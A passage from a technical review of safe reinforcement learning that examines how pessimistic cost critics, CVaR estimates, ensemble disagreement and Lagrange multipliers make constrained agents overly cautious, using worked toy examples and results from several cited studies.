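Yang and colleagues compared WCSAC with a standard Lagrangian method on a task where a point robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. Each step in the hazard cost 1, and the budget was 15. They trained each method three times and tested it on 300 episodes.

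| Method | Average cost | Average cost, worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

All four learned the task to some extent, since a random policy had a return of −20.1. Whether WCSAC was too cautious at α = 0.1 depends on the requirement. If the cost in the worst tenth of episodes must average no more than 15, WCSAC used almost the whole budget. If only the overall average must stay below 15, it was very conservative, and the standard method earned 0.70 more reward within the same budget.

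More caution didn't always come with less reward. WCSAC with α = 0.9 had a higher return than the standard method and less than a third of the cost. There were only three training runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The reduction in very costly episodes is much larger. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) also reports that WCSAC and another CVaR method had fewer violations than methods that limit the average cost.

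The assumption that costs follow a normal distribution is a weak point. On the ramp, the formula gives 0.43 for the worst tenth instead of 0.5. In their follow-up, Yang and colleagues tested the assumption on an invented game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each of up to 100 missions. At low values of α, the critic that assumed a normal distribution kept the agent further below the budget than necessary when total costs had a single peak. It let the agent exceed the budget when some spies had to retire early, which gave the costs two peaks.

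They also tried a critic that predicts many quantiles of the cost, each being the level that a given share of episodes stays below. This version met the budget at every α in both games, although it too became more pessimistic as α fell. So an estimate of CVaR can contain a margin even when CVaR is the right quantity to limit.

Estimates of rare outcomes are also more sensitive to error. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of e, the error in CVaR is at most e/√α. For the worst tenth of outcomes (α = 0.1), this limit is about 3.2e, and the error can be in either direction. The method updates λ from the observed costs of recent episodes, so this error doesn't directly affect λ.

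WCSAC seems too cautious in a small maze from McCarthy and colleagues' paper. The short path to the goal earns more reward and usually costs little, but occasionally a guard appears and the cost is far above the budget. The long path has a fixed cost within the budget. When the guard was rare enough, WCSAC took neither path. A fixed cost has a CVaR equal to its average, so a correct estimate would have allowed the long path. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that the critic overestimated this path's cost and that the agent explored too little to find out.

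### Adding once or at every step

The effect of an addition also depends on where a method applies it. WCSAC trains its mean and variance on ordinary Bellman targets and calculates CVaR only when it updates the policy and λ. A method can instead add an amount b to every target:

c + b + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

The critic learned its prediction for s′ from a raised target as well, so that prediction already contains an addition, and so does the one after it. Over a long episode, the total is

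b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

With b = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the additions total 5, or 3.2 if only 100 steps remain. If the method adds 0.05 only when it chooses the policy, the total stays at 0.05.

Discounting reduces a budget of 25 to about 2.5, so adding 5 to the cost estimate would make a policy with no cost appear to be at twice its budget. Adding 0.025 per step would use up the entire budget even if the agent did nothing unsafe.

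Methods that use several critics can accumulate pessimism in the same way. Keswani and colleagues use the lower prediction from each pair of reward critics in the Bellman target, so pessimism about reward accumulates over time steps. Their CVaR calculation for cost affects only the choice of policy. Pessimism about cost would accumulate if a method used the highest of several cost predictions in the target.

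Bharadhwaj and colleagues' penalty also accumulates, because each raised prediction becomes part of the target for the previous step. In the example with left and right, the penalty added 0.032 on average. If it added that much in every state, the total would approach 3.2. The paper caps Q_C at 1, so the critic would eventually predict that failure is certain in every state.

Accumulation can also keep a margin large where the agent already has plenty of data. Suppose the agent has often taken the first 50 steps of a route, but its critics' estimates differ at the end, so the method adds a margin of 4 there. If the method adds it inside the target, the estimate for the first step still contains 4 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 2.4. Only data from the end of the route can reduce this amount, and the margin may stop the agent from going there.

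There is still a good argument for pessimism inside the target. A budget covers a whole episode, so an agent should account for uncertain costs near the end of a route before it sets out. Underestimates also accumulate. If selection makes every target 0.05 too low, the final estimate is 5 too low, and adding 0.05 per step corrects it exactly. But the correction has to be precise, because adding 0.06 per step would make the estimate 1 too high, which is 40 per cent of a discounted budget of 2.5.

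## How an inflated cost estimate gives up reward

A margin reduces the agent's reward only if it changes what the agent does. It can shrink the set of policies that appear to meet the budget, raise λ, make a safety filter block good actions, or keep the agent from gathering the experience that would correct its estimate. An example with invented figures shows how much reward the agent loses in each case. A courier robot chooses one of three routes at the start of every episode.

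| Route | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 4 | 4 |
| Tunnel | 9 | 9 |
| Bridge | 11 | 14 |

The budget of 10 applies to the average cost over many episodes, so the robot may mix routes. It earns the most reward within the budget by taking the tunnel in four of every five episodes and the bridge in the other, for an average cost of 10 and an average reward of 9.4.

### Fewer policies qualify

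Wu and colleagues state the basic argument as a relation between two sets. If the pessimistic estimate is at least as high as the true cost for every policy, then

{π : pessimistic cost ≤ d} ⊆ {π : true cost ≤ d}

The smaller set may lack some feasible policies, so its best policy can at most equal the best in the larger one.

Suppose the robot overestimates the cost of every route by 3, giving estimates of 7, 12 and 17. The best mixture that appears to meet the budget now uses the park in 40 per cent of episodes and the tunnel in the rest, and its reward is 7.0. Its true cost is 7, so 3 units of the budget go unused.

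If the robot adds 3 only to the bridge's estimated cost, because it has rarely crossed the bridge, the estimates are 4, 9 and 17, and the bridge's share falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent. The robot earns 9.25 at a true cost of 9.625. A margin of 3 gives up 2.4 units of reward in the first case and 0.15 in the second. Even an enormous margin on the bridge could give up no more than 0.4, because the robot can always take the tunnel. If it added more than 6 to every route, no route would appear to meet the budget.

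The subset argument fails if the raised estimate is still too low for some policies. In one of Wu and colleagues' navigation tasks, the estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, which they think happened because costs were rare in that task. Such an estimate can admit infeasible policies while excluding good feasible ones.

Wu and colleagues also varied k, the multiplier on ensemble disagreement, from 0 to 2 on a running task and two navigation tasks. A larger k generally lowered cost, but too large a k limited reward. With k = 0, violations were much more frequent, and on both navigation tasks the agent never settled within the budget. Some pessimism was therefore necessary in these tasks, but Wu and colleagues consider it impractical to control the margin precisely through k, because the margin also depends on the disagreement, which can be unstable.

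### The price of a unit of budget

Let R(x) be the highest reward the robot can earn with an average true cost of at most x. Adding b to every estimate is equivalent to cutting the budget by b, so the loss is R(d) − R(d − b). The slope of R at x is the extra reward that one more unit of budget would buy, and this is the optimal value of the multiplier, λ*(x). The loss adds up these prices over the budget that the margin takes away:

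R(d) − R(d − b) = ∫ λ*(x) dx, from x = d − b to x = d

With a budget between 9 and 14, the robot would use an extra unit of budget to replace some tunnel trips with bridge trips. Each replacement adds 2 reward and 5 cost, so the extra unit would add 0.4 reward. With a budget between 4 and 9, the robot would replace park trips with tunnel trips, and an extra unit would add 1 reward. A margin of 3 removes one unit above 9, worth 0.4, and two units below 9, worth 1 each, so the robot loses 2.4 reward.

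Multiplying the margin by the marginal reward at the original budget gives only 1.2, half the actual loss. This shortcut never overstates the loss when mixing is allowed, because the robot uses its budget on the best opportunities first and each further unit adds the same reward or less. Multiplying the margin by the marginal reward at the reduced budget gives an upper limit on the loss, here 3.

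With a budget of 20, the robot could take the bridge every time, and a margin of 3 would change nothing. With a budget of 15 and accurate estimates, it can still take the bridge every time, so an extra unit of budget would add no reward and λ is also zero. But the margin raises the bridge's estimated cost to 17, which is over budget, and the robot loses 0.8 in reward. A designer therefore can't conclude from a λ of zero under accurate estimates that adding a margin would leave the reward unchanged.

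### Estimated cost and observed cost

These calculations assume that the algorithm compares the pessimistic estimate with the budget d, as Wu and colleagues' algorithm does. That algorithm changes λ in proportion to the average pessimistic estimate minus d. If the robot takes the tunnel every time, its true cost is 9, so λ should fall. But a margin of 3 makes the estimate 12, so λ rises until the robot takes the park often enough to bring the estimate down to 10. By then λ is about 1 instead of 0.4.

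In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) update λ from the undiscounted cost of each training episode instead of the critic's estimate. In their tasks, where the robot sees only camera images, the critic was too biased for the agent to learn a safe policy when λ depended on it. They made the change to stop safety violations, but it also prevents the loss of reward when cost estimates are inflated by the same amount for every action.

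This protection works because a constant cancels in the policy update. If the critic adds b to every action in a state, the policy's average predicted cost there is

Σ π(a|s)(Q_c(s, a) + b) = Σ π(a|s) Q_c(s, a) + b

since the probabilities sum to 1. Changing the policy does not change b, so the gradient is the same as before. The robot therefore compares its routes correctly, λ responds to their real costs, and reward returns to 9.4 even though every estimate is 3 too high.

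A margin that differs between actions doesn't cancel, though λ can sometimes make up for it.

| Margin of 3 added to | Reward, λ from estimates | Reward, λ from observed cost |
|---|---|---|
| No route | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Every route | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Bridge only | 9.25 | 9.4 |
| Tunnel only | 8.2 | 8.2 |

When only the bridge has a margin, updating λ from observed cost restores the full reward, because the multiplier settles at 0.25, low enough to offset the bridge's exaggerated cost. No multiplier can offset the tunnel's exaggerated cost, because a mixture of park and bridge gives the same reward of 9 at a cost of about 11.1, compared with the tunnel's estimated 12. The robot therefore takes the bridge in 60 per cent of episodes and the park in the rest. Its true cost is 10, the full budget, so a check for unused budget would miss the 1.2 units of reward lost to the margin.

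Adding the same amount to the cost estimate at every step can also favour some actions over others. At a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.05 per step adds 3.2 to the estimated cost of a 100-step route and 2.0 to that of a 50-step route, so the longer route looks 1.2 more costly even if it is just as safe. If a fall ends the episode, falling early reduces the added cost.

Observed cost also has drawbacks. It shows an excess only after the agent has gone over the budget, and an average over a few episodes is noisy. A larger sample has to include older data, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that frequent updates based on many steps from earlier policies made λ overshoot. Hogewind and colleagues found that their method was sensitive to the step size for λ. On one task, its cost stayed slightly above the budget until they tripled the step size,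 which also lowered reward.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues combine the two sources. They add the critic's inflated prediction of how a policy update will change the failure rate to the rate they have observed, so an overestimate can still push λ up. (The formula in their appendix has the opposite sign from the one their objective implies. As printed, it would lower λ after too many failures.)

Hogewind and colleagues also compared their agent with LAMBDA, which trains its cost critic on the worst of several simulated futures. LAMBDA stayed below its budget, and its reward on a navigation task called PointGoal2 levelled off before a million steps. Their agent was slightly behind then and needed about 40 per cent more steps to catch up, but it kept improving. They attribute the continued improvement to the agent using more of the budget. That fits the subset argument, but the two methods also differ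 in how they model the environment, and each task had only three training runs.

### Screening out safe actions

An accurate λ may not help if a filter like Bharadhwaj and colleagues' checks each action before the agent takes it. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar check. If the predicted cost of the proposed action is too high, its algorithm creates several alternatives by adding random noise and executes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, regardless of reward.

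Suppose a filter blocks any route with an estimated cost above 10. Even with exact costs, this rules out the bridge and lowers reward from 9.4 to 9, because the filter limits the cost of each route, while the budget limits only the average. With a margin of 3 on every route, the filter also rules out the tunnel, leaving only the park and a reward of 4, compared with 7.0 for the same margin without a filter. The robot's observed cost is then far below the budget, so λ falls to zero, but the filter still blocks the other two routes.

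The loss also now jumps as the margin grows, rather than rising gradually. A margin of 1 on every route leaves the tunnel exactly at the threshold, and the filter gives up no more reward than it did with exact estimates. With any larger margin, it gives up another 5 units at once.

Adding a margin of 7 to every route's cost estimate would put all three above 10, so the robot would fall back on the park, which has the lowest estimate. With unequal margins, this fallback can favour the action with the least uncertain estimate over the safest one.

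### Avoided actions yield no data

An agent usually discovers an underestimate by acting on it. If the robot estimates the bridge's cost at 9, it crosses more often, incurs costs of 14 and corrects its critic. If it estimates the cost at 30, it has little reason to cross, so it may never collect the data that would reduce the margin and correct the estimate. Bethell and colleagues warn that regions with little data can remain "permanently over-penalised". They offer this as a reason for their method but do not measure how often it happens.

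The loop need not be permanent. Suppose the robot starts with a margin of 3 on every route, the margins shrink as it gains experience, and λ is updated from the estimates. At first the robot splits its episodes between the park and the tunnel, which brings their estimates down to 4 and 9. This appears to leave enough budget to cross the bridge in 12.5 per cent of episodes. Those crossings shrink the bridge's margin too, and the robot eventually reaches 9.4.

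Recovery slows as the margin grows. If the estimates for the park and the tunnel are accurate and the bridge estimate includes a margin of b, the robot crosses the bridge in 1/(5 + b) of episodes, which is one in eight for b = 3 and one in fifty for b = 45. A filter that rejects the bridge reduces this share to zero and can make the loop permanent, as can a policy that has to settle on a single route.

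An off-policy learner can reuse crossings from before it became cautious, but its store has a fixed size (200,000 steps for Hogewind and colleagues), and newer steps eventually push the old crossings out. The critic's estimate for the bridge then depends entirely on what it has learned about other places. A neural network may generalise correctly from a similar bridge and improve the estimate without another crossing, but it may also carry over a high cost from a dangerous bridge to a safe one.

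The loop can keep the robot from learning about a whole region as well as a single action. If the bridge leads to a district with many good deliveries, the robot also lacks data on that district. The loss could then be much larger than the 0.4 in the example, and no one could detect it from the robot's records.

### Flat predictions

Bethell and colleagues argue that pessimistic critics often predict a similarly high cost across large areas, so dangerous actions get nearly the same estimate as safe but unfamiliar ones. They measured larger errors in such a critic's cost gradients on one navigation task, and they say the agent stops improving because the critic no longer guides it.

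But flat predictions don't by themselves make an agent passive. Suppose the critic cannot predict more than 15, and the method adds 11 to the estimate for every route. All three estimates are then 15, so the robot chooses by reward alone and takes the bridge every time. Raising λ doesn't change this, because the cost term stays equal across routes. The bridge's true cost is 14, which is 4 over the limit, so extreme pessimism has made the robot less safe. The robot would become passive only if something else, such as a filter, compared the estimates with a threshold and rejected all three routes.

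In practice, predictions are never perfectly flat, and the small differences between them may be mostly error. A high λ magnifies these differences. If two routes are equally safe but the critic predicts a cost of 1 more for the higher-reward one, an agent with λ = 2 gives up as much as 2 units of reward to avoid it. A pessimistic critic can therefore reduce reward even in a safe area, because of the differences between its predictions rather than their overall level.

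Bethell and colleagues add that a conservative critic saturates when λ is high, marking nearly every action as unsafe. However, the loss that trains the critic doesn't include λ in either their method or Bharadhwaj and colleagues', so λ can only affect the predictions indirectly, by changing which actions the policy takes and therefore which data the critic trains on.

### Could a high multiplier be the real cause?

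An agent can also be passive when its cost estimates are accurate. In the example, any λ above 1 makes the park the best choice, which earns a reward of 4 and leaves 6 units of the budget unused. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates how high λ must be for any reduction in cost to outweigh any gain in reward, and lets λ rise that high by design. On two tasks in Bethell and colleagues' experiments, PID Lagrangian, which has no deliberately pessimistic critic, produced agents that incurred no cost but never finished the task.

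The multiplier λ can be too high because it starts too high. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) describes how too large a multiplier keeps an agent pretrained on recorded data from exploring high-reward actions as training continues. λ can also stay high after cost has fallen, because the usual update adds up past excesses over the budget. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) traces the repeated swings in λ and cost to this accumulation, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller to damp them. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated excess grows especially fast when the budget is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the sum with a weighted average,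 which cannot exceed the largest single excess.

If λ responds to observed cost, a high value should be temporary. Suppose λ starts at 1.5 and changes by 0.01 for each unit of cost above or below the budget. While the robot goes through the park, λ falls by 0.06 per update, so the robot switches to the tunnel after nine updates. A real agent may take longer, since its policy may have stopped trying alternatives by then.

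If λ depends on the pessimistic estimate, a high λ is no longer a rival explanation, because the margin may have raised it and would keep it high for as long as the estimate stayed at the budget. To test this, a researcher could retrain the agent using observed cost to update λ, while still using the pessimistic estimate to update the policy. If the agent started using its budget and earned more reward, the margin had been acting through λ. If the agent stayed passive while λ fell, the cause would have to be something else, such as unequal margins, a filter or missing data.

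## Why cost critics disagree where data are plentiful

If ensemble disagreement comes only from missing data, a margin based on it should disappear in well-explored regions and so reduce reward only slightly.

Suppose a robot falls on one ramp crossing in twenty, each fall costs 1, and each critic averages a separate record of n crossings. The critics' estimates then have a standard deviation of about 0.22/√n around the true cost of 0.05 per crossing. This standard deviation is about 0.07 after ten crossings and 0.007 after a thousand.

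Real cost critics differ from this in two ways. They usually train on the same stored steps, so after ten crossings they may agree only because they have all seen the same ten. They may also still disagree after a thousand crossings, because they are neural networks that learn from their own predictions while the policy changes.

### Causes of lasting disagreement

In many ensembles, each critic builds its Bellman target from its own prediction for the next state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, if two critics' predictions for that state differ by 1, their targets differ by 0.99, even though both observed the same step. Small errors then add up along a trajectory. If each critic makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every step, the error in its long-run estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Giving every critic the same target removes this source of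 disagreement, but an error in the shared target then affects all the critics without making them disagree.

Critics also disagree because the policy keeps changing. Each change alters the future costs that the critics have to predict, even for an action the agent has taken thousands of times. Suppose the true cost rises by 0.01 per update. A critic that closes 1 per cent of the gap between its estimate and the true cost at each update ends up about 1 too low, and one that closes 2 per cent ends up about 0.5 too low. Their estimates then differ by about 0.5 for as long as the cost keeps rising at this rate.

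When costs are rare and large, estimates of the average cost vary from sample to sample. If one crossing in a hundred ends in an accident that costs 50, the average cost is 0.5 per crossing. An estimate from 1,000 crossings has a standard deviation of 0.16, because one sample may contain seven accidents and another thirteen. To reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the average cost, a critic needs about 100 accidents, or 10,000 crossings. As the agent becomes safer, it has fewer accidents, so collecting enough of them takes longer.

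Training itself adds noise that no amount of data removes. In its simplest form, a critic moves a fraction η of the way towards each new sample:

Q ← Q + η(sample − Q)

The variance of Q levels off at η/(2 − η) times the variance of the samples instead of falling to zero. On the ramp, with η = 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate stays at about 0.05, as large as the true cost, whether the robot has crossed a thousand times or a million. With η = 0.001, it is about 0.005. If the critics draw their samples separately, this noise makes them disagree, and a method that treats disagreement as a sign of missing data will misclassify aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. If they draw the same samples in the same order, most of the noise shifts their estimates together and so causes little disagreement.

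Finally, errors spread from rarely visited states to familiar ones. Each critic uses the same parameters for every state, so an update for a rarely visited state also changes predictions for familiar states, by a different amount in each critic. Bellman targets also carry disagreement about the unfamiliar end of a route back to its familiar first steps. This second source of disagreement can be justified, because the total cost of the route is uncertain.

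| Cause | More data | Slower updates | A different estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics learn from their own predictions | Help if they shrink single-step errors | Only dampen swings | A shared target removes it |
| The policy keeps changing | Help only if they come from the current policy | Slower policy updates remove it, slower critic updates make it worse | Adding up the current policy's observed costs removes it but is noisier |
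| Costs are rare and large | Remove it slowly | Can't make up for missing accidents | Little help |
| Training is noisy | No help at a fixed step size | Slower critic updates remove it | Averaging a critic's parameters over many updates removes most of it |
| Errors spread from other states | Help only if they come from those states | No lasting help | Observed costs stop the spread through targets but not through shared parameters |

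### How noise becomes caution

Suppose M critics estimate the same cost, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each critic is right on average, but the highest of their estimates is not. For two estimates x and y,

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

The first term averages to the true cost. The second averages to σ/√π, or 0.56σ, because the average distance between two such estimates is 2σ/√π. With four critics, the highest estimate is on average 1.03σ above the true cost, and with ten it is 1.54σ above. Adding critics therefore makes the ensemble's average more accurate but its maximum less accurate.

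This upward bias is the same whether the noise comes from missing data or from a large step size. Adding a multiple of the critics' standard deviation to their average prediction has a similar effect, because a standard deviation is never negative, so errors in it cannot cancel.

The upward bias can be large if the method uses the maximum of the critics' estimates in its Bellman targets. With two critics and noise of σ = 0.05, each target is about 0.028 too high. Over a long episode at γ = 0.99, the excess adds up to about 2.8, so noise alone could push the estimated cost over a discounted budget of 2.5.

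The same errors also push estimates down when the agent selects actions with low estimated costs. Suppose the agent takes the highest of M estimates for each action, then chooses the action with the lowest result. The table shows how far the chosen action's estimate is from its true cost, in units of σ, assuming that all actions have the same true cost and all errors are independent.

| Number of critics | One action | Choice of five actions |
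|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.16 |
| 2 | +0.56 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +0.85 | 0.00 |
| 4 | +1.03 | +0.24 |
| 10 | +1.54 | +0.89 |

With two critics and five actions, the estimate is too low, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that some underestimation remained when they used the higher of two critics' estimates. With three critics, the two effects cancel, and with four or more, the estimate is too high. But three is not a safe choice in general, because the balance also depends on how the errors are related.

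If each critic's error is the same for every action, the agent cannot exploit it by choosing between actions, so the full upward bias from taking the maximum remains. If the error differs between actions but all the critics share it, taking the maximum has no effect, and the estimate is 1.16σ too low however many critics there are. When λ is near zero, the policy hardly selects for low cost, so little offsets the upward bias.

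Noise is therefore most likely to cause lasting caution when the ensemble is large, the critics' errors are mostly independent, and the agent has few actions of similar cost. Under other conditions, noise can make the agent underestimate its costs even in a well-explored region.

### Testing disagreement against missing data

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) tested whether disagreement between cost critics responds to missing data. They froze 15 trained policies from three simulated robot tasks and trained new ensembles of five critics on recorded episodes. They trained one set of ensembles without the fifth of the steps that had the largest sensor readings. They trained a control set on the same number of steps, drawn at random from all the training episodes. They then measured how well disagreement identified the removed region in separate episodes.

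The measure was the probability that a random step from the removed region has higher disagreement than a random step from elsewhere, so 0.5 means chance. It was 0.585 in the control ensembles and 0.753 when the data were missing. With a region chosen along a random direction instead, the probabilities were 0.571 and 0.670. Missing data therefore raise disagreement, and since the policies were fixed, a changing policy cannot explain the difference.

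They also added noise to the control ensembles' training targets, with the same standard deviation as the targets themselves. Removing data still gave scores 0.126 and 0.110 higher than adding noise. But the score depends only on how steps rank by disagreement. If noise raised disagreement equally everywhere, the score would stay the same, while every margin based on disagreement would grow. The experiment shows that disagreement is higher where data are missing, but not that it is close to zero where data are plentiful.

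In a separate, less favourable test, Hou and colleagues compared disagreement with the critics' actual errors on 223,607 steps from the same 15 policies, using the costs that followed each step. The rank correlation was −0.030 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.168 to 0.096). Disagreement was also little better than chance at finding the tenth of steps with the largest errors (0.520 on the scale above). The steps came from each policy's settled behaviour, so the critics probably had plenty of data for many of them. A margin proportional to disagreement would have been no larger, on average, where the critics' errors were larger.

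The shared target may be partly responsible, because critics trained on the same target may also share its errors. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that removing data by sensor reading raised the correlation between disagreement and error by 0.128 when critics were trained on the observed total costs, but by 0.003 when they were trained on the usual shared target.

Evidence from reward critics also points to the training method. In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) trained agents on fixed datasets and subtracted a multiple of the critics' disagreement from the reward target. They report that disagreement was lower with this penalty than without it, whether the data came from untrained, partly trained or expert agents. Only the target had changed, so disagreement cannot depend on the data alone.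 Disagreement was also generally higher with data from untrained agents, which is consistent with poor coverage raising it. They did not study cost critics or count visits.

### What the disagreement penalty did to reward

BCPPO is a constrained version of proximal policy optimization, a common on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. BCPPO's five critics share one Bellman target. At every update, each critic skips a new random fifth of the steps. With three passes over the data, the chance that a critic never trains on a given step is below 1 per cent, so the critics differ mainly in their starting parameters and in how often they use each step.

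The penalty uses a formula that Louis Bachelier published in 1900 for pricing financial options. The formula gives the average amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a reference level, counting zero when it falls short. Hou and colleagues set this level about 1.8 standard deviations above the critics' average prediction. The average then cancels out, leaving

penalty = 0.0145 σ

where σ is the disagreement. The method is therefore a scaled disagreement penalty, as they acknowledge. It affects only the policy update, so it does not build up in the critics' targets. λ multiplies the penalty together with the predicted cost and depends on observed costs, so the penalty does nothing when λ is zero.

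The comparison covered seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs each. The cost was a small penalty for large movements plus a penalty of 5 or 10 whenever the robot's sensor readings exceeded a threshold. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower cost in its worst test episodes than BCPPO on any task. On Ant, though, BCPPO left most of its cost budget of 3.4 unused. Its return was 1,287 at an average cost of 0.117 per step, while Constrained Policy Optimization reached 4,574 at 0.652.

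Disagreement can't be the main reason for what looks like excess caution here. On Ant, λ was above zero in only 0.1 per cent of the recorded updates, so the penalty was almost never active. Two other methods from the same research code, neither with a disagreement penalty, had returns of 910 and 797, while the three methods from an established software library all had returns above 3,700. The gap may therefore come from differences in implementation.

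A better comparison removes only the penalty. Hou and colleagues did this on three tasks, with five shorter training runs for each version.

| Task | Return, with penalty | Return, without | Average cost, with penalty | Average cost, without | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button1 | 16.3 | 15.1 | 0.285 | 0.216 | 0.65 |
| Push1 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.290 | 0.305 | 0.65 |
| Hopper | 851 | 534 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

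Only Push1, where a robot pushes a box to a goal, shows the pattern that excess caution would produce. Removing the penalty raised return by 0.65, a large difference compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.18), and average cost stayed below half the budget. But in the main experiment, which lasted twice as long, BCPPO reached a return of 0.72 on this task with the penalty on. The penalty may therefore have delayed learning without lowering the final return, but no equally long run without it is available for comparison. On the other two tasks, average return was higher with the penalty.

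Hou and colleagues write that disagreement between critics can reflect "benign instability", in which case the penalty can be unnecessarily restrictive. They do not claim to know when that happens. They add that disagreement is neither the probability of a rare event nor a bound on the critics' error, and that the penalty does not guarantee any level of safety.

### Prediction error and a cautious shield

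In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) used the maximum of four cost critics to shield an agent that had finished training. In-context reinforcement learning agents adapt to a new task by using a record of their recent experience, with no further change to their parameters. For continuous actions, the shield samples eight candidates from the agent's policy and compares the highest of the four cost predictions for each with the remaining budget. If that prediction exceeds the budget by x, the shield multiplies the candidate's weight by e^(−x), so an excess of 1 cuts the weight to 37 per cent of its original value.

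In practice, the shield multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before the comparison, which offsets some of the pessimism. Training also adds pessimism, because each target uses the higher of two predictions drawn at random from the four critics. The same critic can be drawn twice, so if the critics' errors are independent, this raises the target by an average of 0.42σ at each step. With a discount of 0.999 and episodes of 200 steps, even σ = 0.01 could raise the estimated cost at the start of an episode by about 0.8. The budgets in the running tasks ranged from 0 to 5.

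The shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded one on four of five tasks. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the shield cut average cost from 1.84 to 0.35 and average return from 253 to 154. The shielded agent used only a small part of the average budget of about 2.5.

HalfCheetah also had the largest errors in the agent's learned model of how its internal representation of the task changes from step to step. The average error was 0.046, about five times that of the next-highest task. Kwon and colleagues call this a plausible explanation for the cautious behaviour. Model error alone cannot explain it, because the shield chooses actions using only the critics' predictions. The errors could matter indirectly if a poor internal representation also made the critics worse. However, the model's errors changed the critics' cost predictions least on HalfCheetah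 (by 0.043, against 0.051 to 0.36 elsewhere), although the units differ between tasks.

With five tasks, there is a one in five chance that the largest model error and the only loss of reward would fall on the same task by coincidence. On Ant, the other running task, the shield also cut cost by 74 per cent while return rose by 31 per cent, so using the maximum of four critics doesn't always reduce reward. Kwon and colleagues did not report disagreement between the critics, so their results cannot show whether noisy disagreement caused the caution on HalfCheetah.

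On HalfCheetah, both return and cost rose when more candidate actions were sampled. With only eight candidates, the shield may often have had none that was both fast and within budget, so some of the lost reward may come from sampling too few actions.

### Disagreement before a failure

Disagreement between critics can also be a useful warning. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained one policy to keep a simulated cart on its track and stop its pole from tilting too far, then froze that policy and its critics. A second policy learned to move the cart to chosen positions. The safety policy took over whenever the critics predicted that recovery would take too long.

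The number of mistakes depended strongly on the safety policy. One policy had no mistakes in any of its three training runs, while another had more than 25. Every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. In an episode that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues present as typical, the critics disagreed strongly before the failure. The researchers attribute the disagreement to too little training in those states and suggest using it to decide when to switch.

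The alternative, switching earlier everywhere, prevented all mistakes in testing but left the cart able to reach few of its goals. If disagreement between the critics identified the unfamiliar states, the agent could be cautious only there.

One episode cannot show how reliable the warning is, though. They do not report how often the critics disagreed just as strongly before the pole recovered. Frequent false alarms would bring back the excess caution. Hou and colleagues' data are more informative. In seven policies that sometimes triggered the large charge for extreme sensor readings, a step with the charge had higher disagreement than a step without it 87 per cent of the time. Disagreement can therefore mark dangerous situations even when it is a poor guide to the size of the critics' errors.

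### What a direct test would require

None of these studies compares disagreement between cost critics with how often the agent has visited each state-action pair. The claim that disagreement stays high in well-explored regions is therefore better supported by argument than by measurement. Hou and colleagues came closest, but they removed all of a region's data and did not measure how disagreement changes as visits increase from ten to a thousand to a million.

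To test whether missing data explains the disagreement between critics, a researcher could use a small simulated task where they can count visits and calculate the true costs. They would hold the policy fixed, add data, and record how much the critics disagree at each state and action. If the disagreement kept falling roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, missing data would be enough to explain it. If it levelled off, repeating the test with a smaller step size would show how much of the remainder was training noise, and letting the policy change again would show how much more came from the moving target. The researcher would also have to check visits to later states, because an often-visited state can lead to a rarely visited one.

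Some ensemble methods keep the critics different to make their disagreement a better measure of missing data. One adds a different fixed random function to each critic's prediction. Training can cancel this function where there are data, but elsewhere the critics continue to disagree. Other methods penalise critics for being too similar. Both approaches address false agreement where data are scarce, such as when critics match after ten crossings because they were trained on the same ten. Neither removes the noise from large training steps or a changing policy, and penalising similarity could also increase disagreement in well-explored regions.

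## Shrinking the safety margin during training

Some methods add a safety margin of kσ to their cost estimates, where σ measures how much the critics disagree and k is a multiplier. A method can shrink this margin by bringing the critics into closer agreement, which lowers σ, or by lowering k when the agent's observed costs are below the budget.

Wu and colleagues used the first approach in their 2024 method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL). Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), a method from 2021, used the second. Both need fresh experience, which an agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot collect.

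### Bringing the critics into agreement

CAL fixes a problem in SAC-Lag, the Lagrangian version of a standard off-policy algorithm. Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lag on Hopper and on PointButton2, a navigation task in which a robot must press the right button and avoid obstacles. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The estimates were much too low, and the agent kept to its budget poorly.

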